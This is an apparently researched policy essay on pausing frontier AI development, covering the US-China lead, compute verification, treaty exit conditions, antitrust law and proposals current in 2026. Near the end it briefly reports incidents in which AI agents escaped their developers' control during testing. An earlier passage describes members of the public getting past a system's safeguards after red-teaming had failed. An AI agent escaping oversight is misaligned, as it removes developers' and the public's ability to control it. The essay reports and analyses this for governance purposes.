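Five American AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the industry's leaders crowded around a single table. Five is a reasonable estimate of how many American companies can train a model at or near the frontier, close to the four that Mowshowitz counted in 2023. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not far behind, and a pause among American companies would not bind them.

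Estimates of the American lead over China in AI models are rough. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a lead of about seven months. The lead in chips is larger. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, so better chips haven't produced an equally large lead in models.

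The size of its lead over China limits how much time the United States can gain by slowing down alone. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, it will catch up seven months after American companies stop completely. If American companies work at half speed instead, China will catch up after fourteen months, and the companies will have made seven months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, they delay their own progress by seven months. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is longer than the delay in this example.

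This calculation is crude. If Chinese developers learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Stricter limits on chip exports could also lengthen the American lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep export limits in place.

### What waiting would cost

In 2026, investors expected AI companies to grow enormously. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was $30 trillion. Such a figure includes every sale a company might conceivably compete for, so it is a poor forecast, but it shows what the company was promising. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

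Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so investors can now react to its safety decisions within minutes. They took the six-week delay to pretraining calmly. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but rose on the day of the announcement. A year's delay would test investors much more. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, so the law doesn't oblige it to race. But it would still have to pay for staff and data centres while a rival sold better models.

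Basu reports that OpenAI put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests Altman expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

### What inspectors could see

A training run above a set amount of computation is a narrow enough activity to prohibit, and the largest runs need buildings that are hard to hide. A frontier data centre can draw a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and satellites can photograph the site during construction. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a data centre of that size is 12 months, and that the fastest any frontier data centre has been built is around four months. Inspectors could find the big sites, count the chips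 and check how heavily they are used. It would be harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

Research is much harder to monitor. A better training method can start as an idea tested in small experiments, and a company can use it without building anything. For this reason, Finke warns that a limit on computation would not stop AI from improving. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed for a given result. After five years, a company within the limit could train a model that would take 32 times as much computation today. The limit would have to fall over time to keep capabilities from increasing.

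An AI treaty that covered only large training runs could fail as the 1963 test ban did, when weapons development continued through underground tests. Companies would put more effort into improving their methods instead.

Embedded evaluators could see some of what satellites miss. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. But a company has to let them in, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company giving American evaluators free access to its offices, or an American company doing the same for Chinese evaluators.

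### Chips as a substitute for grants

Anyone hoping to enforce a pause would probably start with the supply of chips. A government that controls exports of the most advanced chips can refuse them to a country or company that breaks an agreement, much as NIH could withdraw a grant.

Control of the chip supply is a weaker tool, though. NIH wanted researchers to follow its guidelines, whereas Nvidia makes more money when its customers build faster, and its chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown. Chips already in data centres would also keep working after a government stopped new sales. A country that expects to lose its supply also has a strong reason to make its own chips.

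Finke describes a more ambitious proposal, in which governments would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could stop the others' development by withholding its key. No such system exists. Finke thinks that without one, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a weak reason to give up a technology they think might decide who dominates the world.

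### What would end a pause

Finke's main subject is the exit condition. The paper examines treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and finds none that would end once a specified goal was met. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early. An AI agreement also needs a condition for ending, because many of its supporters want the technology eventually.

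The paper rates possible exit conditions by how well they track the real danger (accuracy) and how easily everyone can tell that someone has met them (verifiability).

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can spend the pause preparing to race |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Good behaviour by restricted models says little about stronger ones |
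| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs cooperation that governments may never achieve |

The most accurate condition for ending a pause is also the hardest to specify. Developers could pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output, and end the pause only if they fail. Finke gives an example of how such a test can mislead. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester got past a system's safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

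Finke therefore recommends putting off the decision. Countries would limit computation for five years and set up an organisation to propose exit conditions during that time. If they could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A country could leave earlier with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Four months is the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

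Unlike the gene-editing summit of 2015, this plan gives somebody the job of working out when the restriction should end. But a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension.

### When an agreement to slow down could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including most deals in which competitors limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could automatically condemn a joint pause too, because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

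Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more open to the argument in the case of AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider that a losing defendant can owe three times the damages, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

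In an assurance game, written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating give each company confidence in the others. They also make a pause legally dangerous, because a plaintiff could use them in court to prove that an agreement existed. Under one proposal, each company would sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would test models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would restrict another company's output.

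Fear of such lawsuits may already limit cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they concentrated on models they had already released, and an earlier article in Lawfare suggests they may have been worried about regulators.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, making subscriptions less valuable. To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed, because rivals may lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides for itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to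 the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which competitors may generally do together.

Companies that want to slow down have several ways to reduce the legal risk.

| Route | Why it is safer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each company slows down alone | There is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Officials publish guidance or review a plan in advance | Companies learn whether federal officials would object | States and customers could still sue |
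| Congress grants an exemption | It protects whatever conduct the law covers | Companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion |
| Congress requires a slowdown | Companies are obeying a law | Congress has to pass it |

An informal request from the government would give AI companies limited protection from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and said that officials' tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The Defense Production Act lets the government formally sponsor a voluntary agreement, which gives companies that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. But Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, so using it to slow an industry down would stretch its purpose.

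Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and regulators for the exemption, and that the administration thought they were trying to protect their own position. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics from the left, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

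The antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) generally opposed an exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

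In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors, which might lead to new guidance. They took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). In November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a law requiring companies to stop at specified danger levels, because nobody can call obeying a statute a conspiracy. But in June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

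### The proposals and their status

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Stop companies using a much stronger new model to improve later ones until the wait ends | Part of Amodei's outline for a law; not enacted |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's data-centre moratorium | Stop construction of new AI data centres | Not enacted |
| Manchester Compact | Commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Britain plans to seek it in 2027 |
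| White House accord | Commit companies to outside evaluators and independent board oversight | Signed, but only "morally binding" in Trump's words |
| Treaty limiting computation | Cap the size of training runs in every country that joins | Researchers' drafts; no government has adopted one |

Amodei's waiting period is the most precise of the American proposals. Under the text Lifland quotes, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase somebody would have to define. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait, so the real delay could be shorter than the AI Futures Project estimates.

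The rest of Amodei's outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models even before release. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The one-page accord the companies signed in September mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

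Sanders's moratorium would restrict the supply of computing power, which inspectors can check fairly easily. But companies could continue their research in their existing data centres.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. Britain will pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would address human control and incident reporting, but the announcement included no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

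### How much to slow down, and with whom

Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week after rejecting a pause in his November essay, he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can arrange such a freeze. Felstead quotes a similar promise Anthropic made earlier in the year, to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would make such a promise, but it commits Anthropic to very little until someone develops a way to verify compliance.

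The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland argues for pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. He considers many years of slowdown necessary, far longer than the American lead would last, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough.

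Amodei's essay rarely mentions international coordination, and Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks domestic measures could make the risk very small. Some extra months might be valuable if Amodei is right about how hard the safety problem is, but they would mostly postpone the danger if Lifland is right.

Lifland's plan also leaves little time to negotiate an agreement. Governments negotiated for almost five years before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. A seven-month lead would run out long before talks of that length ended, unless China slowed down during them. The plan would let American companies start again if the lead were running out, but the pause would already have used up much of it without producing an agreement.

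Supporters of a treaty want every country to hold off building superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can control it. They argue that a system nobody can control would be a disaster whether the United States, China or anyone else built it, so winning the race would be worthless. Governments would have to believe this to agree to a treaty. Finke assumes that countries willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites the 2023 extinction statement as support. Leading researchers from the United States and China signed that statement, but signing required no action, so it is weak evidence of what governments would give up.

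Trump and Sacks oppose a slowdown for different reasons. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump sees leadership in AI as part of the competition with China. Sacks worries more about a cartel, in which the leading companies use safety rules to keep out new ones. Competition with China is a reason not to slow down alone, but not a reason to reject a treaty that China also obeys. Fear of a cartel is a good reason to refuse a broad antitrust exemption, but it doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself and lets its rivals catch up. A treaty that governments wrote and enforced could answer both objections, if they could agree on one and verify compliance. Garekar considers major legislation or global cooperation unlikely until there has been a serious incident.

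### Where the history misleads

Frontier models help companies build their successors, so a company that pauses alone can fall further behind each month as its rivals' models speed up their research. Recombinant DNA did not speed up its own development in this way. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 could expect to return to much the same field, but an AI company could not be sure of that after even a six-month pause.

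This also makes rules about publication or sales less useful. Breit's committee could keep a paper out of print, and a drug regulator can keep a product out of hospitals. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research without releasing it. OpenAI's agents caused the 2026 incidents while the company was still testing them. Amodei's waiting period is unusual because it regulates what happens inside the company.

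In several earlier cases, sensible rules became easier to get as time passed. Experience showed, for example, that most recombinant DNA experiments were safe. With AI, governments may instead find restraint harder the longer they wait. Today the largest training runs need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which a few companies supply. Better methods will let more people train a dangerous model with fewer chips, and China may eventually make enough good chips to ignore American export controls. Governments are also coming to rely on AI. Trump launched an AI system for finding federal services on the same day he announced the safety accord.

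Employees may lose influence too. If AI models do most of the research, a company can more easily ignore staff who object than Google could over Project Maven.

The argument is strongest about chips over the long run. Over the next year or so the trend may reverse, since Feith expects the gap between American and Chinese chips to widen. The political part is less certain. Companies with trillion-dollar valuations can lobby hard against limits, but another escape by AI agents could make voters and legislators much more willing to impose them. Governments might also get better at verification if they began developing the tools now. If they waited for a serious incident, they would have to build an inspection system during an emergency, when the companies and their rivals abroad might already have models that do most of their own research.
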